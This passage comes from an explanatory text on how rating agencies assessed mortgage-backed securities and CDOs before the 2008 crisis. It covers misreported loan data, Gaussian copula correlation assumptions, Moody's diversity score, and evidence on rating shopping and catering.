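A seller can also hide risk in the mix of a pool. Suppose borrowers with a credit score of 750 have a 2% chance of default, those with 650 have 8%, and those with 550 have 32%. Here are two pools with an average score of 650:

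| Pool | Average score | Expected defaults | Expected loss if each default costs 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every borrower at 650 | 650 | 8% | 3.2% |
| Half at 550, half at 750 | 650 | 17% | 6.8% |

The mixed pool is more than twice as risky because the chance of default rises faster as scores fall. The weak borrowers raise the default rate of their half by 24 percentage points, while the strong ones lower theirs by only 6.

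Michael Lewis's book *The Big Short* (2010) reports that lenders mixed loans with high and low credit scores to reach the average the rating agencies wanted. This would not have worked against a model that scored each loan separately, as S&P's LEVELS did, but it could have worked wherever an analyst relied on summary figures.

Showing the full spread of scores would not solve the problem either. Suppose half the loans in a pool have low scores and half have high loan-to-value ratios, and each weakness triples a 4% chance of default. If every loan has exactly one weakness, 12% of the pool should default, but if half the loans have both weaknesses and the rest have neither, 20% should default. Separate summaries of scores and loan-to-value ratios would be identical for the two pools.

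### False statements

Scoring every loan doesn't help if the data are false. A $160,000 mortgage on a house appraised at $200,000 has a reported loan-to-value ratio of 80%. If the house is really worth $160,000, the true ratio is 100%. It is also 100% if the appraisal is right but the file omits a $40,000 second mortgage. A borrower can also claim to live in a house bought as an investment, which makes the loan look safer because people try harder to keep the homes they live in.

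Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015), in *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, compared what sellers told investors with other records on the same borrowers. They found false information about the borrower's housing equity in 7–14% of loans. These loans defaulted 70% more often than similar loans, yet investors did not get a discount on the pools that contained them. The economists concluded that the false information probably entered late in the chain of sales. If so, a rater might have caught some of it just by comparing the seller's data with the lender's original file.

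Griffin and Maturana (2016), in *Who Facilitated Misreporting in Securitized Loans?*, looked for unreported second mortgages, false claims of occupancy and inflated appraisals. About 48% of loans had at least one of these signs, and those loans were 51% more likely to become seriously late. The 48% figure is much higher than the other study's partly because it includes inflated appraisals, which they identified by estimating what each house was really worth. Some of the appraisals they flagged were probably honest disagreements about value. Neither study's headline figure counts false statements of income, which were especially easy to make on low-documentation loans.

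### What a rater could have noticed

One warning sign was available before any borrower defaulted. Rajan and colleagues calculated that the credit score and loan-to-value ratio explained 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997, 14% in 2000, 32% in 2003 and 50% in 2006. Lenders were increasingly setting rates from the recorded numbers alone, and an agency could have done the same calculation with files it already had. If the rise had come from credit scores becoming more informative, default predictions should have become more accurate, but they were getting worse.

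Those errors took two years to measure. By early 2004, a rater with the 1997–2000 model could have seen that it missed a quarter of the defaults on 2001 loans. By early 2005, the rater could have seen that it missed a third of the defaults on 2002 loans, and by early 2006, 42% of those on 2003 loans.

A rater that refitted its model every year would have found the trend harder to spot. On low-documentation loans, the refitted model's error stayed near 3 points for loans made in 2001, 2002 and 2003. It reached 5.2 points for 2004 loans, whose two-year record was complete only at the end of 2006. Refitting improves forecasts, but it also adjusts for part of the drift each year. A simple precaution is to keep an old version running and track how its errors grow.

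The agencies do not seem to have acted on such signs. Rajan and colleagues found that, in pools from 2005 and 2006 where at least 30% of loans had low documentation, the subordination below the AAA tranches bore almost no relation to how much the default model had underestimated each pool's defaults. In November 2007, months after the mass downgrades had begun, S&P raised its predicted defaults on loans with no documentation by about 60%.

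Checking a sample of files would have been quicker. If 10% of the loans in a pool contain a detectable false statement, a random sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one. A sample of 200, about 5% of the 3,949 loans in the Goldman deal, would estimate the rate to within about 4 percentage points. In late 2007 Fitch examined 45 subprime loans that had defaulted early and found signs of fraud or misrepresentation in almost every file. Fitch had picked loans that were likely to be bad, so its result is weak evidence about the average loan, but it shows that an agency could find these problems when it looked.

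### Were lenders aiming at the rating models?

S&P licensed its LEVELS model to lenders and investment banks, which could run a pool through it before asking for a rating. This access had a sensible use, because a lender that knows how much protection a loan will need can price it properly. But it also let sellers swap loans in and out of a pool until the required protection fell.

The evidence that sellers tailored mortgage pools to the rating agencies' models is weaker than the evidence that lenders' incentives changed. The 620 credit score threshold came from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, so a cluster of loans just above it doesn't show that anyone was targeting an agency's model. False property values don't show this either, because they mislead banks and investors as well as agencies. In their 2009 draft, Rajan and colleagues describe lenders who stop gathering information that buyers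 won't pay for. Lenders could do that without knowing anything about a rating model. The version published in 2015 puts more weight on lenders choosing loans that score well on the reported details despite other signs of trouble. That is closer to gaming, but it would work against any buyer who relied on the same details.

A more direct test would compare pools from before and after a change to a rating model. If sellers were tuning their pools to the model, new pools should shift towards loans whose risk the new version underestimated. S&P's adjustments of March 2005 made such a test possible, but none of these studies ran it.

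The answer affects what an agency should do. It can keep part of its model secret, or change it without notice, to counter sellers who tune their pools. Secrecy will not make a lender resume interviewing borrowers. To encourage that, the agency could check files itself, or demand more protection unless the lender keeps a share of its loans. In the interview example above, screening becomes profitable again once the lender keeps more than 40%.

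## Rating CDOs: the correlation assumption

When a bank put RMBS tranches into a CDO, the rating agency had to judge how likely they were to default together. Suppose two bonds each pay $1 or nothing, and each defaults half the time. A bank pools them and issues two $1 tranches. The junior tranche fails if either bond defaults, and the senior tranche fails only if both do. If the bonds are independent, the senior tranche fails with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If they always default together, it fails with probability 0.5 and is no safer than either bond.

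The pool loses $1 on average in both cases. Correlation only changes who bears the loss. The junior tranche fails 75% of the time if the bonds are independent and 50% of the time if they move together. An agency that underestimates correlation will therefore give too high a rating to the senior tranches, which made up most of a CDO.

For two bonds with the same default probability *p*, the default correlation is (*q* − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*)), where *q* is the probability that both default. It is 0 for the independent bonds and 1 for the pair that moves together. A real CDO might hold a hundred bonds with a correlation between 0 and 1, so the agencies needed a model.

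### The one-factor Gaussian copula

By late 2005 all three agencies used versions of the Gaussian copula. In its simplest form, each bond has a hidden score

*X* = √ρ·*M* + √(1 − ρ)·*Z*.

*M* is a factor that all the bonds share, such as the state of the housing market, and *Z* is the bond's own luck. Both follow a standard bell curve. A bond defaults if its score falls below Φ⁻¹(*p*), the level that a standard normal variable falls below with probability *p*. Each bond thus has the same chance of default whatever the value of ρ, which measures how closely the scores move together. (This is a different scale from the default correlation above. With *p* = 5%, a ρ of 0.30 gives a default correlation of about 0.10.)

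Once *M* is known, each bond's chance of default is

Φ((Φ⁻¹(*p*) − √ρ·*M*) / √(1 − ρ)).

In a very large pool, individual luck averages out, so this is also the share of bonds that default. If *p* = 5%, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is −1.645. Only one outcome in a thousand is worse than *M* = −3.09. At these values, with ρ = 0.05, the expression in the outer brackets is (−1.645 + 0.224 × 3.09) / 0.975 = −0.98, and 16% of the bonds default. With ρ = 0.30, it is (−1.645 + 0.548 × 3.09) / 0.837 = 0.06, and 52% default.

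| ρ | Median share defaulting | One-in-a-thousand bad outcome | Chance that more than 30% default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.6% | 16% | 1 in 5 million |
| 0.10 | 4.1% | 24% | 1 in 7,000 |
| 0.20 | 3.3% | 38% | 1 in 230 |
| 0.30 | 2.5% | 52% | 1 in 72 |

The average is 5% in every row, but the median falls as correlation rises. Strongly correlated bonds usually do better than their average and occasionally do far worse. An analyst who sees a few years with hardly any defaults may conclude that the bonds are safe, although strongly correlated bonds would produce the same record most of the time.

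### Moody's binomial method

Until 2005 Moody's rated these CDOs with a simpler method, which Gary Witt explained to the inquiry commission (Witt 2010, *Statement of Gary Witt*). Witt joined Moody's CDO group in 2000 and was one of its managing directors from March 2004 to September 2005.

The method replaced the real pool with a smaller number of imaginary bonds that defaulted independently. Moody's called that number the diversity score. It chose the score so that the share of bonds defaulting had the same average and standard deviation in both pools. For *n* identical bonds with default correlation *c*, this gives a score of

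*D* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*),

which can never exceed 1/*c*. A hundred bonds with a default correlation of 14% count as only 6.7 independent ones.

Witt's example is a $100 million pool of BBB corporate bonds that supports a $70 million senior tranche. Each bond has a 5% chance of default and pays nothing if it does. With a diversity score of 10, the senior tranche fails if at least four of the ten imaginary bonds default, and the probability of that is about 0.1%. With a score of 20, it fails if at least seven of the twenty default, and the probability is about 1 in 30,000. The tranche would be rated roughly Aa2 in the first case and clearly Aaa in the second, although the actual bonds are the same.

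The 5% came from the bonds' ratings. Moody's looked up each bond's grade in a table based on the long-run performance of its ratings and read off a default probability. For a CDO made from RMBS tranches, this meant that the agency's estimate of mortgage losses fed straight into the next calculation. If it had been too generous to the RMBS, the CDO analysts started with a default probability that was too low. The table extends Witt's example to show how much damage this could do:

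| Diversity score | Senior tranche fails if bonds default 5% of the time | If 10% | If 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.38% | 2.6% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 1.3% | 12% |
| 20 | 0.003% | 0.24% | 8.7% |

At a diversity score of 10, doubling the bonds' default probability makes the senior tranche 12 times more likely to fail. At a score of 20, the same doubling makes it 70 times more likely to fail. Errors in estimating the default probability and correlation of RMBS tranches also tended to occur together, because an analyst who did not expect house prices to fall would underestimate both.

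### Where the correlations came from

Moody's could not measure the correlation between RMBS defaults directly, because hardly any RMBS had defaulted. Its September 2000 methodology paper acknowledged this and based the correlation figures on "a priori views" of how the asset classes were related. Witt understood the figures to be educated guesses from discussions with the analysts who covered each kind of security.

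According to Witt's reconstruction, in 2004–2005 Moody's used a default correlation of 14% between two bonds of the same type, and 3% between a bond backed by home equity loans and one backed by what it later called Alt-A and subprime mortgages. A pool of a hundred bonds of one type therefore had a diversity score of 6.7, while a pool with fifty of each had a score of 10.7. In the example above, a seller who switched from the first pool to the second would cut the senior tranche's estimated chance of failure by almost three-quarters, even though both pools held only housing debt.

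The method suited the first CDOs of this kind better. Between 1999 and 2002, a typical one had about a third of its money in RMBS, a quarter in commercial mortgages, and the rest in manufactured housing, credit cards, aircraft leases and other assets. Several of these other assets, notably aircraft leases and manufactured housing, then suffered heavy losses, and buyers responded by concentrating on mortgages. The average diversity score of CDOs made from lower-rated tranches fell from 17 in 2003 to 14 in 2004.

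Witt worried about this trend because a model that assumes independent bonds poorly describes a pool whose bonds depend on each other. Working at night and on weekends, he developed a version of the binomial method that explicitly included correlation. Moody's published it in August 2004 but did not adopt it for these CDOs. In June 2005, Moody's instead chose the Gaussian copula, which the other agencies and the investment banks were already adopting. Witt accepted the decision but had reservations about the copula's thin tails, which give extreme joint outcomes a low probability.

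The new correlations drew on more data. For securities issued a year apart, Moody's set ρ at 27% between two subprime RMBS, 4% between a subprime RMBS and one backed by prime or "midprime" mortgages, and 3% between a subprime RMBS and a bond backed by credit card debt. Moody's thus treated subprime mortgages as barely more correlated with other American mortgages than with credit card debt.

The switch to the copula tightened standards for some CDOs and may have loosened them for others. For one sample pool of lower-rated tranches with 21% subordination, Witt calculated an expected loss of 0.0113% under the new method and 0.0050% under the old one, so the new method was stricter at the Aaa level. He thought it might have lowered standards for the minority of CDOs made from bonds rated A or better. Looking back, he agreed that both sets of correlations should have been higher.

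### Repackaging the middle tranches

In *The Economics of Structured Finance* (2008), Coval, Jurek and Stafford simulated two rounds of securitization to see how errors grow. They started with 40 pools of 100 bonds, each with a 5% chance of defaulting within five years and returning half its value if it did. The junior tranche of each pool took losses up to 6% of the pool's value, the middle or "mezzanine" tranche took the next 6%, and the senior tranche covered the remaining 88%. They then pooled the 40 mezzanine tranches and divided that pool the same way. This second round resembles a CDO made from RMBS tranches.

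They call their starting correlation 0.20, but the default rates they report match the formula above with ρ = 0.04, apparently because they used 0.20 as the weight on the shared factor, which is √ρ. On the scale used here, their increases to 0.40 and 0.60 take ρ to 0.16 and 0.36. Each column below changes one assumption:

| Tranche | Starting rating | ρ = 0.16 | ρ = 0.36 | Bonds default 7.5% of the time | 10% | 12.5% |
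|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-round senior | AAA | A+ | BBB- | AAA | A+ | BBB- |
| First-round mezzanine | BBB- | BB- | B+ | B+ | CCC | CC |
| Second-round senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | B- |
| Second-round mezzanine | AAA | B+ | C | BBB- | Below the scale | Below the scale |

The second-round mezzanine tranche is the most fragile. It starts at AAA even though its pool contains only BBB- securities. If the original bonds default 7.5% of the time instead of 5%, their rating slips only from BB+ to BB-, but this tranche falls to BBB-. If they default 10% of the time, the tranche loses half its expected payoff.

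The second-round senior tranche looks robust mostly because Coval and colleagues made a favourable assumption. They let bonds within a pool be correlated but kept the 40 pools independent of each other. Mortgage pools are not independent if house prices fall across the whole country.

The copula formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose all the pools are very large and share one factor *M*, with ρ = 0.20. The mezzanine tranches all begin to lose money at the same moment, when 12% of the bonds have defaulted, which has a probability of 9.2%. A second-round senior tranche protected against the first 12% of losses begins to lose money when 13.4% of the bonds have defaulted, which has a probability of 7.1%. The second securitization has barely reduced the risk, whereas with independent pools it could turn BBB- securities into AAA ones.

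Each RMBS already held loans to thousands of borrowers, so one family's illness or job loss hardly mattered to a BBB tranche. Something that affected many borrowers together could still destroy the tranche, and adding more such tranches to a CDO gave little protection against that. Thin tranches made the problem worse, because a similar rise in losses across several deals could wipe out all their BBB tranches.

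### How much data a senior tranche needs

Could the agencies have solved the problem by collecting more data? Heitfield (2009), in *The Past as Prologue*, tested this under generous assumptions. Erik Heitfield, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, imagined an analyst who knew the correlation and the loss on each default exactly, and could observe an unlimited number of loans every year. The analyst had to estimate only the loans' default probability, which was really 10%. The senior tranche had 18% subordination and a true default probability of about 0.9%. In repeated simulations, 90% of the analyst's estimates for that tranche fell within these ranges:

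| Years of data | Range of estimates |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03% to 3.50% |
| 10 | 0.12% to 2.66% |
| 30 | 0.34% to 1.81% |

An analyst with five years of data could easily have judged the tranche to be thirty times safer than it was. Even an unlimited supply of loans would not help, because all the loans in a given year share the same *M*, so five years of data give only five observations of that factor. Heitfield found that an analyst needs about six times as many years of data to rate the tranche as precisely as an ordinary loan with the same default probability. Real analysts also had to estimate the correlation, and their data on subprime loans came almost entirely from a boom.

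Even a perfect estimate would not have made the ratings comparable. Heitfield compared a single loan and several senior tranches that all had a default probability of about 0.9%. In the worst 2% of economic conditions, the loan defaulted 7.9% of the time. A senior tranche backed by 25 loans defaulted 32% of the time, and one backed by an unlimited number defaulted 46% of the time. The tranche with the more diversified pool did worse because it needed less subordination to reach the same rating, and almost all of its remaining risk was shared across the loans.

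An investor who owned many such tranches would therefore see few failures in ordinary years and many in a bad one. Coval and colleagues compare senior tranches to insurance against an economic catastrophe and argue that buyers should have demanded a much higher return than on corporate bonds with the same rating.

### The same structure in deal after deal

*The alchemy of CDO credit ratings* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) found that CDOs were too alike for an agency's rating mistakes to cancel out, as some might have if it had judged each deal separately. Of the 531 CDOs in the paper's data, issued between 2000 and September 2007, 63% used one of four combinations of rated tranches. By value, about 71% of the securities were rated AAA, although 85% of the deals held loans with an average rating of B, well below investment grade. Loan quality had no visible connection with which of the four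 structures a deal used.

The economists Benmelech and Dlugosz suspected that arrangers were working from a standard template designed to get the highest ratings at the lowest cost. S&P gave arrangers its CDO model for free, so they could see how much AAA debt a pool would support before asking for a rating, though S&P's committee might still adjust the result. The economists describe their idea of a template as speculation, and investors' preferences could also explain some of the uniformity among CDOs.

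These CDOs were backed by corporate loans, not mortgages, and by early 2009 they had held up much better than the mortgage CDOs. Uniformity is harmful only if the shared assumptions are wrong, because every deal then has the same flaw. Coval and colleagues mention an extreme case from May 2008, when Moody's acknowledged that a bug in one model had led it to give AAA ratings to billions of dollars of securities.

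A second paper by Benmelech and Dlugosz, *The Credit Rating Crisis* (2010), examined 534 insured CDOs made from asset-backed securities, most of them issued in 2005–2007. On average, 70% of the assets were RMBS or securities backed by home equity loans, and another 19% were tranches of other CDOs that were also concentrated in housing. About three-quarters of the assets dated from 2005 and 2006. An error about recent mortgages therefore affected nearly everything these CDOs owned, sometimes through three layers of securities.

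A second rating offered little protection. S&P and Moody's gave the same initial grade to about 70% of the tranches they both rated, and S&P and Fitch agreed on 81%. This agreement was weak evidence that the ratings were right, because the agencies used similar models and had seen the same few years of data, so they were likely to make the same mistakes.

### Was correlation too hard for anyone to estimate?

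Witt defends Moody's by arguing that almost the whole market failed to grasp the scale of the housing bubble before 2007. Higher correlations would have been hard to justify from the data available in 2005, and investors did not seem worried. The extra interest they demanded on Aaa tranches of these CDOs had fallen from more than 0.60 percentage points in 2003 to less than 0.30 by June 2005.

Some of the firms that knew the CDOs best also lost the most. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that large arrangers, such as Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS, and guarantors, such as AIG, suffered the biggest losses. They had believed their own models and kept the tranches that seemed safest, so it is hard to argue that they all knew the assumed correlations were too low.

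This is good evidence that the mistake was made in good faith, but weaker evidence that it was unavoidable. The banks used the same kind of copula as the agencies, so their confidence was not an independent check. Market prices were not independent either, because many buyers relied on the ratings.

Nobody could have estimated the correlation ρ precisely, but a rater did not need an estimate to see that mortgage defaults would rise in every region if house prices fell nationally. Much of the defence of low values for ρ relied on the idea that if borrowers in one region defaulted, successful loans elsewhere would make up for the losses. The data fitted this view because past housing busts had been regional.

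In August 2005, Bank B gave a 5% probability to a meltdown scenario severe enough to wipe out the BBB tranches of a deal like Goldman's. A CDO made entirely from such tranches would then have lost nearly everything, including its AAA tranche. Bank B's figures therefore implied a default probability of about 5% for that AAA tranche, while Fitch's standard for AAA over ten years was 0.19%. Older mortgages would have reduced the danger, since the borrowers had built up more equity, but most of the collateral in these CDOs was recent.

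Benmelech and Dlugosz cite industry experts who warned in January 2003 that models could underestimate default correlation and the effect of economy-wide shocks. In 2005 analysts at Wachovia called S&P's assumption of zero correlation between companies in different industries "outdated and implausible". The analysts were discussing corporate CDOs, but the weakness was the same. S&P was treating borrowers in different categories as unrelated, although a recession could hurt them all.

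On a March 2007 conference call about subprime securities, an investor asked Fitch what would happen if house prices fell by 1% to 2% a year for an extended period. According to the investor's firm, Fitch answered that its models would break down completely, and that a 2% decline might harm even AA or AAA tranches.

Moody's assumption of a 4% correlation between subprime and other mortgages is therefore harder to excuse than its uncertainty about the true figure. A cautious agency could have treated all recent mortgage securities as a single category, or tested each CDO against a nationwide fall in house prices.

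A rating agency could also have accounted for its uncertainty about the correlation in the rating, as Coval and colleagues recommend. In the large pool above, the chance that more than 30% of the bonds default is 1 in 5 million if ρ is 0.05 and 1 in 72 if it is 0.30. An agency that thinks 0.05 is probably right, but gives 0.30 a one-in-four chance, should put the risk at about 1 in 290. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that 0.05 is wrong. Rating CDOs this way would have left the banks with far fewer AAA securities to sell.

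## Settling the rating with a paying issuer

The agency and the bank began their discussion of a rating with a model's estimate. Rating an RMBS or a CDO typically took two to six weeks, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. During that time bankers and analysts argued over how features of the deal should affect its ratings, and the bank could still resize the tranches or swap some of the assets.

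*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) describes the usual order of events for CDOs. The bank sent a term sheet to one or more agencies. While an analyst worked on it, the bank's sales staff presented the deal to investors. The prospectus usually made particular ratings a condition of the sale, such as AAA from S&P and Aaa from Moody's on the top tranche. If the bank and the agency could not agree on the assumptions, the bank could pay a small fee to break the contract and try another agency.

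An agency therefore earned its full fee only if it offered ratings that the bank was willing to use. At the height of the market, fees ran from $50,000 to more than $1 million a deal. Losing a client could cost far more than one fee. Merrill Lynch had arranged about a quarter, by value, of the CDO tranches that Moody's rated, according to a tally that Senate investigators reprinted. Moody's revenue from RMBS and CDOs rose from $61 million in 2002 to $208 million in 2006. Its managers treated market share as a measure of their own work, and one listed protecting Moody's share of a CDO market first among his main achievements of 2005.

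Moody's chief credit officer told the investigators that rating shopping was commonplace. A bank would ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most favourable, and investors saw only the ratings it had bought. Moody's had lost business to rating shopping in 2004, after it adopted a stricter method for the lower tranches of home-equity deals. Banks did not hire it to rate some of those deals, and that summer at least three CDOs came to market without a Moody's rating.

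Investors penalized some bonds for lacking a Moody's rating, but not all. BBB bonds without one generally yielded 1.5 to 2 percentage points more than those with one. But the AAA tranche of one of the three CDOs paid the same spread as that of an earlier, Moody's-rated CDO in the same series. Most of the money was in the AAA tranches, where a bank could drop the stricter agency at no visible cost.

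### What bankers and analysts wrote to each other

The investigators published 100 exhibits for their April 2010 hearing, including some emails about small technical concessions. In February 2006 an S&P analyst gave a pool of mortgages from the lender EMC extra credit for its older loans, which lowered the AAA loss protection from 28.75% to 28%. A colleague doubted that this would satisfy EMC and asked what the next step was.

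In May 2006 the BBB- tranche of a Citigroup CDO called Madaket Funding narrowly failed one of S&P's cash-flow scenarios. The banker asked S&P to ignore that scenario because it assumed defaults later than the average life of the assets. The lead analyst disliked such waivers but leaned towards granting this one, since the tranche passed every test under S&P's newer model. A committee member agreed. The banker had a reasonable technical argument and also a sale to complete, and we can't tell from the email thread which mattered more.

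Another exchange shows how much a committee could decide without explanation. In 2005 Goldman Sachs was arranging a $1.5 billion CDO called Adirondack when it made a late change that left about 13% of the portfolio dependent on payments from Goldman itself. S&P normally limited how far a AAA deal could rely on a firm with Goldman's lower rating. Its analysts asked Goldman to pay one period in advance, and Goldman declined. S&P settled for a promise that Goldman would find a replacement or post collateral if its own rating fell. Three analysts had voted against the compromise in writing. One later complained that they had lost to four "mystery voters" whose reasoning nobody had recorded, so no one could apply it to the next deal.

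An issuer could also use one concession to seek another. Richard Michalek, the Moody's CDO specialist, wrote in May 2006 that Credit Suisse wanted a lower fee and a lighter review for a follow-up deal because Moody's had accepted the first one. Moody's had meant some of the fixes in that first deal to apply only once. In October he warned colleagues that concessions made to get deals rated "will be used against us".

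The exchange that comes closest to a trade of fees for ratings took place in June 2007. A Moody's analyst told Merrill Lynch that she could not finish rating a CDO until they had settled the fee. The banker accepted the fee on the understanding that Moody's would keep working towards "some middle ground with respect to the ratings". The exchange is damning, but it does not show that Moody's then changed a rating.

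Several well-known lines look different in context. When a Morgan Stanley banker wanted to delay a stricter method in August 2006, the S&P analyst defending it asked how many millions the bank paid S&P and how often he had accommodated the bank on tight deals. In May 2006 a UBS banker wrote that S&P's planned changes would "kill your resi biz" and might force UBS to use only Moody's and Fitch for CDOs. S&P went ahead with the changes, though the manager responsible conceded that S&P had been a notch or two more lenient than Moody's for the past year or two. A colleague replied to the March 2005 complaint about having to "massage" S&P's new mortgage model that everyone agreed the required protection had to rise, but not nearly as much as it did in the new version.

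Employees sometimes refused to bend the criteria. In June 2005, the employee who had complained about the massaging told colleagues that S&P's criteria were not negotiable and that bending them to win a deal put the whole firm at risk.

The investigators were looking for misconduct when they chose these exhibits from millions of pages. Some exhibits concern Japanese mortgages or corporate loans, which had little to do with the American housing market. The SEC's staff went through more than two million emails, and S&P's president told Congress in October 2008 that the staff had found no evidence of S&P lowering its standards to please issuers. The exhibits show that bankers applied pressure and that analysts sometimes gave way, but finding out how often this happened, or how much it moved the average rating, requires looking at large numbers of deals.

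### Did mortgage ratings keep up with risk?

The most complete study of RMBS ratings, by Ashcraft and colleagues, covers 3,144 deals containing 12.1 million loans. They asked whether a deal of a given riskiness got the same rating in 2007 as in 2004. Answering that requires a measure of risk that an agency could have calculated at the time, because any measure that uses data from the crash will make the ratings look bad.

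They therefore built a deliberately simple default model, using only variables that the agencies' own models also used. It predicted whether a loan would be at least 90 days late, repossessed or paid off at a loss within a year. The inputs included the borrower's credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the level of documentation, local unemployment and the past year's growth in house prices. They fitted the model separately for each of 14 half-years of deals, using only data that ended three months before the half-year began. For example, predictions for deals from early 2006 used data up to September 2005.

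In the second step, they related each deal's AAA subordination to its predicted default rate, allowing for excess spread, bond insurance and how concentrated the loans were in a few states. They treated any change in subordination over time that these factors could not explain as a change in the agencies' standards.

Actual subordination on subprime deals rose from 2001 to the end of 2004, then stayed roughly flat until the middle of 2007. Adjusted for risk, it also rose until the end of 2004, so the agencies were getting stricter in those years. But between the first quarter of 2005 and the second quarter of 2007, risk-adjusted AAA subordination fell by 13 percentage points on subprime deals and 3 points on Alt-A deals, as the loans got riskier and the agencies did not ask for more protection.

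The 13-point drop equals about three-quarters of the average subprime deal's subordination, which was 17.6%. (Ashcraft and colleagues describe the subprime and Alt-A drops as each about half the sample average, which is roughly right for Alt-A but too low for subprime.) On an average-sized deal of $749 million, the drop meant that about $97 million of AAA bonds would have missed that grade under the standards of early 2005.

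The exact figure depends on the model. About half of the drop comes from slowing house-price growth, which raised predicted defaults from late 2005. An agency that looked past short-term market swings might have ignored the slowdown, and the agencies said they tried to keep corporate ratings stable through the business cycle. But standards also fell when the economists held house-price growth fixed. The basic result hardly needs a regression, because early defaults were rising and most recorded loan characteristics were getting worse while subordination stayed the same.

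Deals from the same quarter also differed in ways the ratings missed. If two deals had the same shares of AAA and investment-grade bonds, but the simple model predicted 10% more defaults for one, that deal had 8–15% more serious defaults in its first year. Deals with many low-documentation loans did worse still, even after allowing for the model's higher predictions for them. Both patterns appear in every year from 2001 to 2007. In most years the simple model explained more of the variation in first-year defaults than the agencies' subordination levels did, although it had the advantage of being built to predict those defaults.

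The ratings still contained information, since deals with more subordination generally had more defaults. And the low-documentation result does not show whether agencies inflated ratings deliberately. Some theories predict that agencies will inflate ratings most on products that are hard to evaluate, and loans with unverified income are hard to evaluate. But Rajan and colleagues found that low-documentation loans had become riskier in ways the recorded data did not capture, so an honest agency with an outdated model would have made the same mistake.

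Standards fell just when banks were issuing the most deals, about 250 a quarter, which suggests that incentives played a part. Models of reputation predict this, since an agency has more to gain from leniency during a boom. They are less able to explain why standards tightened before 2005, when business was also growing fast. Ashcraft and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, that the agencies reacted late to past defaults. Early defaults were fairly high on deals from 2001 and 2002 and low on those from 2003 to 2005, so an agency that reacted late would have tightened and then relaxed its standards at about the times observed. They do not consider their results conclusive about incentives. The 13-point drop is good evidence that the agencies could have done better with the data they had, but much weaker evidence about why they did not.

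### CDO ratings above the model

For CDOs, researchers have been able to compare an agency's ratings with the output of its own model. Griffin and Tang obtained data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 from one of the three large agencies, which they do not name. For each deal they knew how much of it the agency's credit-risk model would support at AAA, and how much the agency actually rated AAA. Their 2009 draft gives these averages:

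| CDOs | AAA share supported by the model | Actual AAA share |
|---|---|---|
| All 916 | 63.4% | 75.5% |
| The fifth with the lowest model share | 42.6% | 69.4% |
| The fifth with the highest model share | About 85% | 85.3% |

In 84% of cases, the agency allowed a larger AAA tranche than its model supported. Deals that did badly in the model got the largest additions, so CDOs with very different assets ended up with AAA tranches of similar size. The average addition grew every year after 2004 and reached 18.2 percentage points in 2007.

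A rating committee is supposed to use its judgement, and the agencies openly listed factors that might justify departing from the model, such as an experienced manager, insurance or a backup source of cash. These factors explained almost none of the additions, and neither did the separate cash-flow analysis, which Griffin and Tang could check for 408 of the deals. The agency later downgraded deals with larger additions more severely, a result that also appears in the published version, Griffin and Tang (2012). If the committee had known something useful that the model left out, those deals should have held up at least as well as the others.

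This is strong evidence that the adjustments made the ratings worse, but it is less clear that the agency made them to please banks. A committee might have sincerely but mistakenly thought that its model was too harsh on unusual deals, and so adjusted every deal towards a familiar structure.

A second finding in the draft is harder to explain as a forecasting mistake, because the agency did not need to predict house prices to follow its own standards. It published a table of the highest default probability it would accept for each grade. Until the end of March 2007, fewer than 2% of its AAA CDO tranches met the published AAA standard, and more than 92% met only the standard for AA. From about April 2007 nearly all new deals complied, but the agency kept monitoring older deals under the looser standard. However, the looser standard added only about 2.7 percentage points to the average AAA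 share. For grades of BBB and below, which made up about 5% of the rated bonds by value, the agency was stricter than its published table.

*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) is the best attempt to separate bias from honest error. It compares the assumptions that one agency's ratings department used for a new CDO with those that its surveillance department used when it first reviewed the same deal. Both departments used the same model, but only the ratings department had to win business from banks. If the agency had simply been too optimistic about housing, both departments should have been equally optimistic.

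The ratings department's assumptions were more favourable than the surveillance department's. Changes to the assets after closing, long delays between the two reviews and the 2007 market collapse did not explain the difference. The CDOs for which the ratings department had made more generous assumptions were also more likely to be downgraded later. Under the surveillance department's procedures, about a fifth of the CDOs would have had at least one AAA tranche that failed the agency's main test. The comparison covers one agency, and the two departments may have differed in training or habits as well as incentives. Even so, the surveillance department reached less favourable conclusions about the same deals, which makes it hard to argue that nobody could have known better.

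### Shopping, catering and large issuers

An issuer can get an inflated rating even when every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies estimate how much subordination a AAA tranche needs, the correct figure is 20%, and their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A bank that needs one rating will hire the agency with the lowest figure, which will be about 17.5% on average.

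Shopping for a lenient rating mostly stops working if investors insist on two ratings. The bank then hires the two most lenient of the three agencies and has to satisfy the stricter of those two. That agency's estimate is the middle one of the three, and it will be right on average. At least two agencies rated the senior tranches in more than 99% of the deals that Ashcraft and colleagues studied, so shopping among honest agencies cannot easily explain inflated AAA ratings on mortgage deals. Shopping could matter more for junior tranches, which often had a single rating.

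The evidence on securities rated by only one agency is mixed. Benmelech and Dlugosz found in *The Credit Rating Crisis* that agencies more often downgraded securities that had started with a single rating, and took this as a sign that issuers had shopped for ratings. Ashcraft and colleagues found the same pattern in subprime deals, but few of those deals had only one rating. Griffin and Tang found that the effect disappeared in their CDO data once they controlled for the year of issue.

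Agencies can also compete by lowering their own standards to match a rival's, which economists call catering. A second rating then offers no protection, because both agencies have lowered their standards. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, tested the two explanations on CDOs. AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one, although they should have been safer if shopping were the main problem. An agency was also more likely to rate more generously than its own model implied when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. This fits the 2006 emails, in which bankers told each agency what the other would accept. Investors' rule of asking for two opinions therefore looks much less useful than the arithmetic above suggests.

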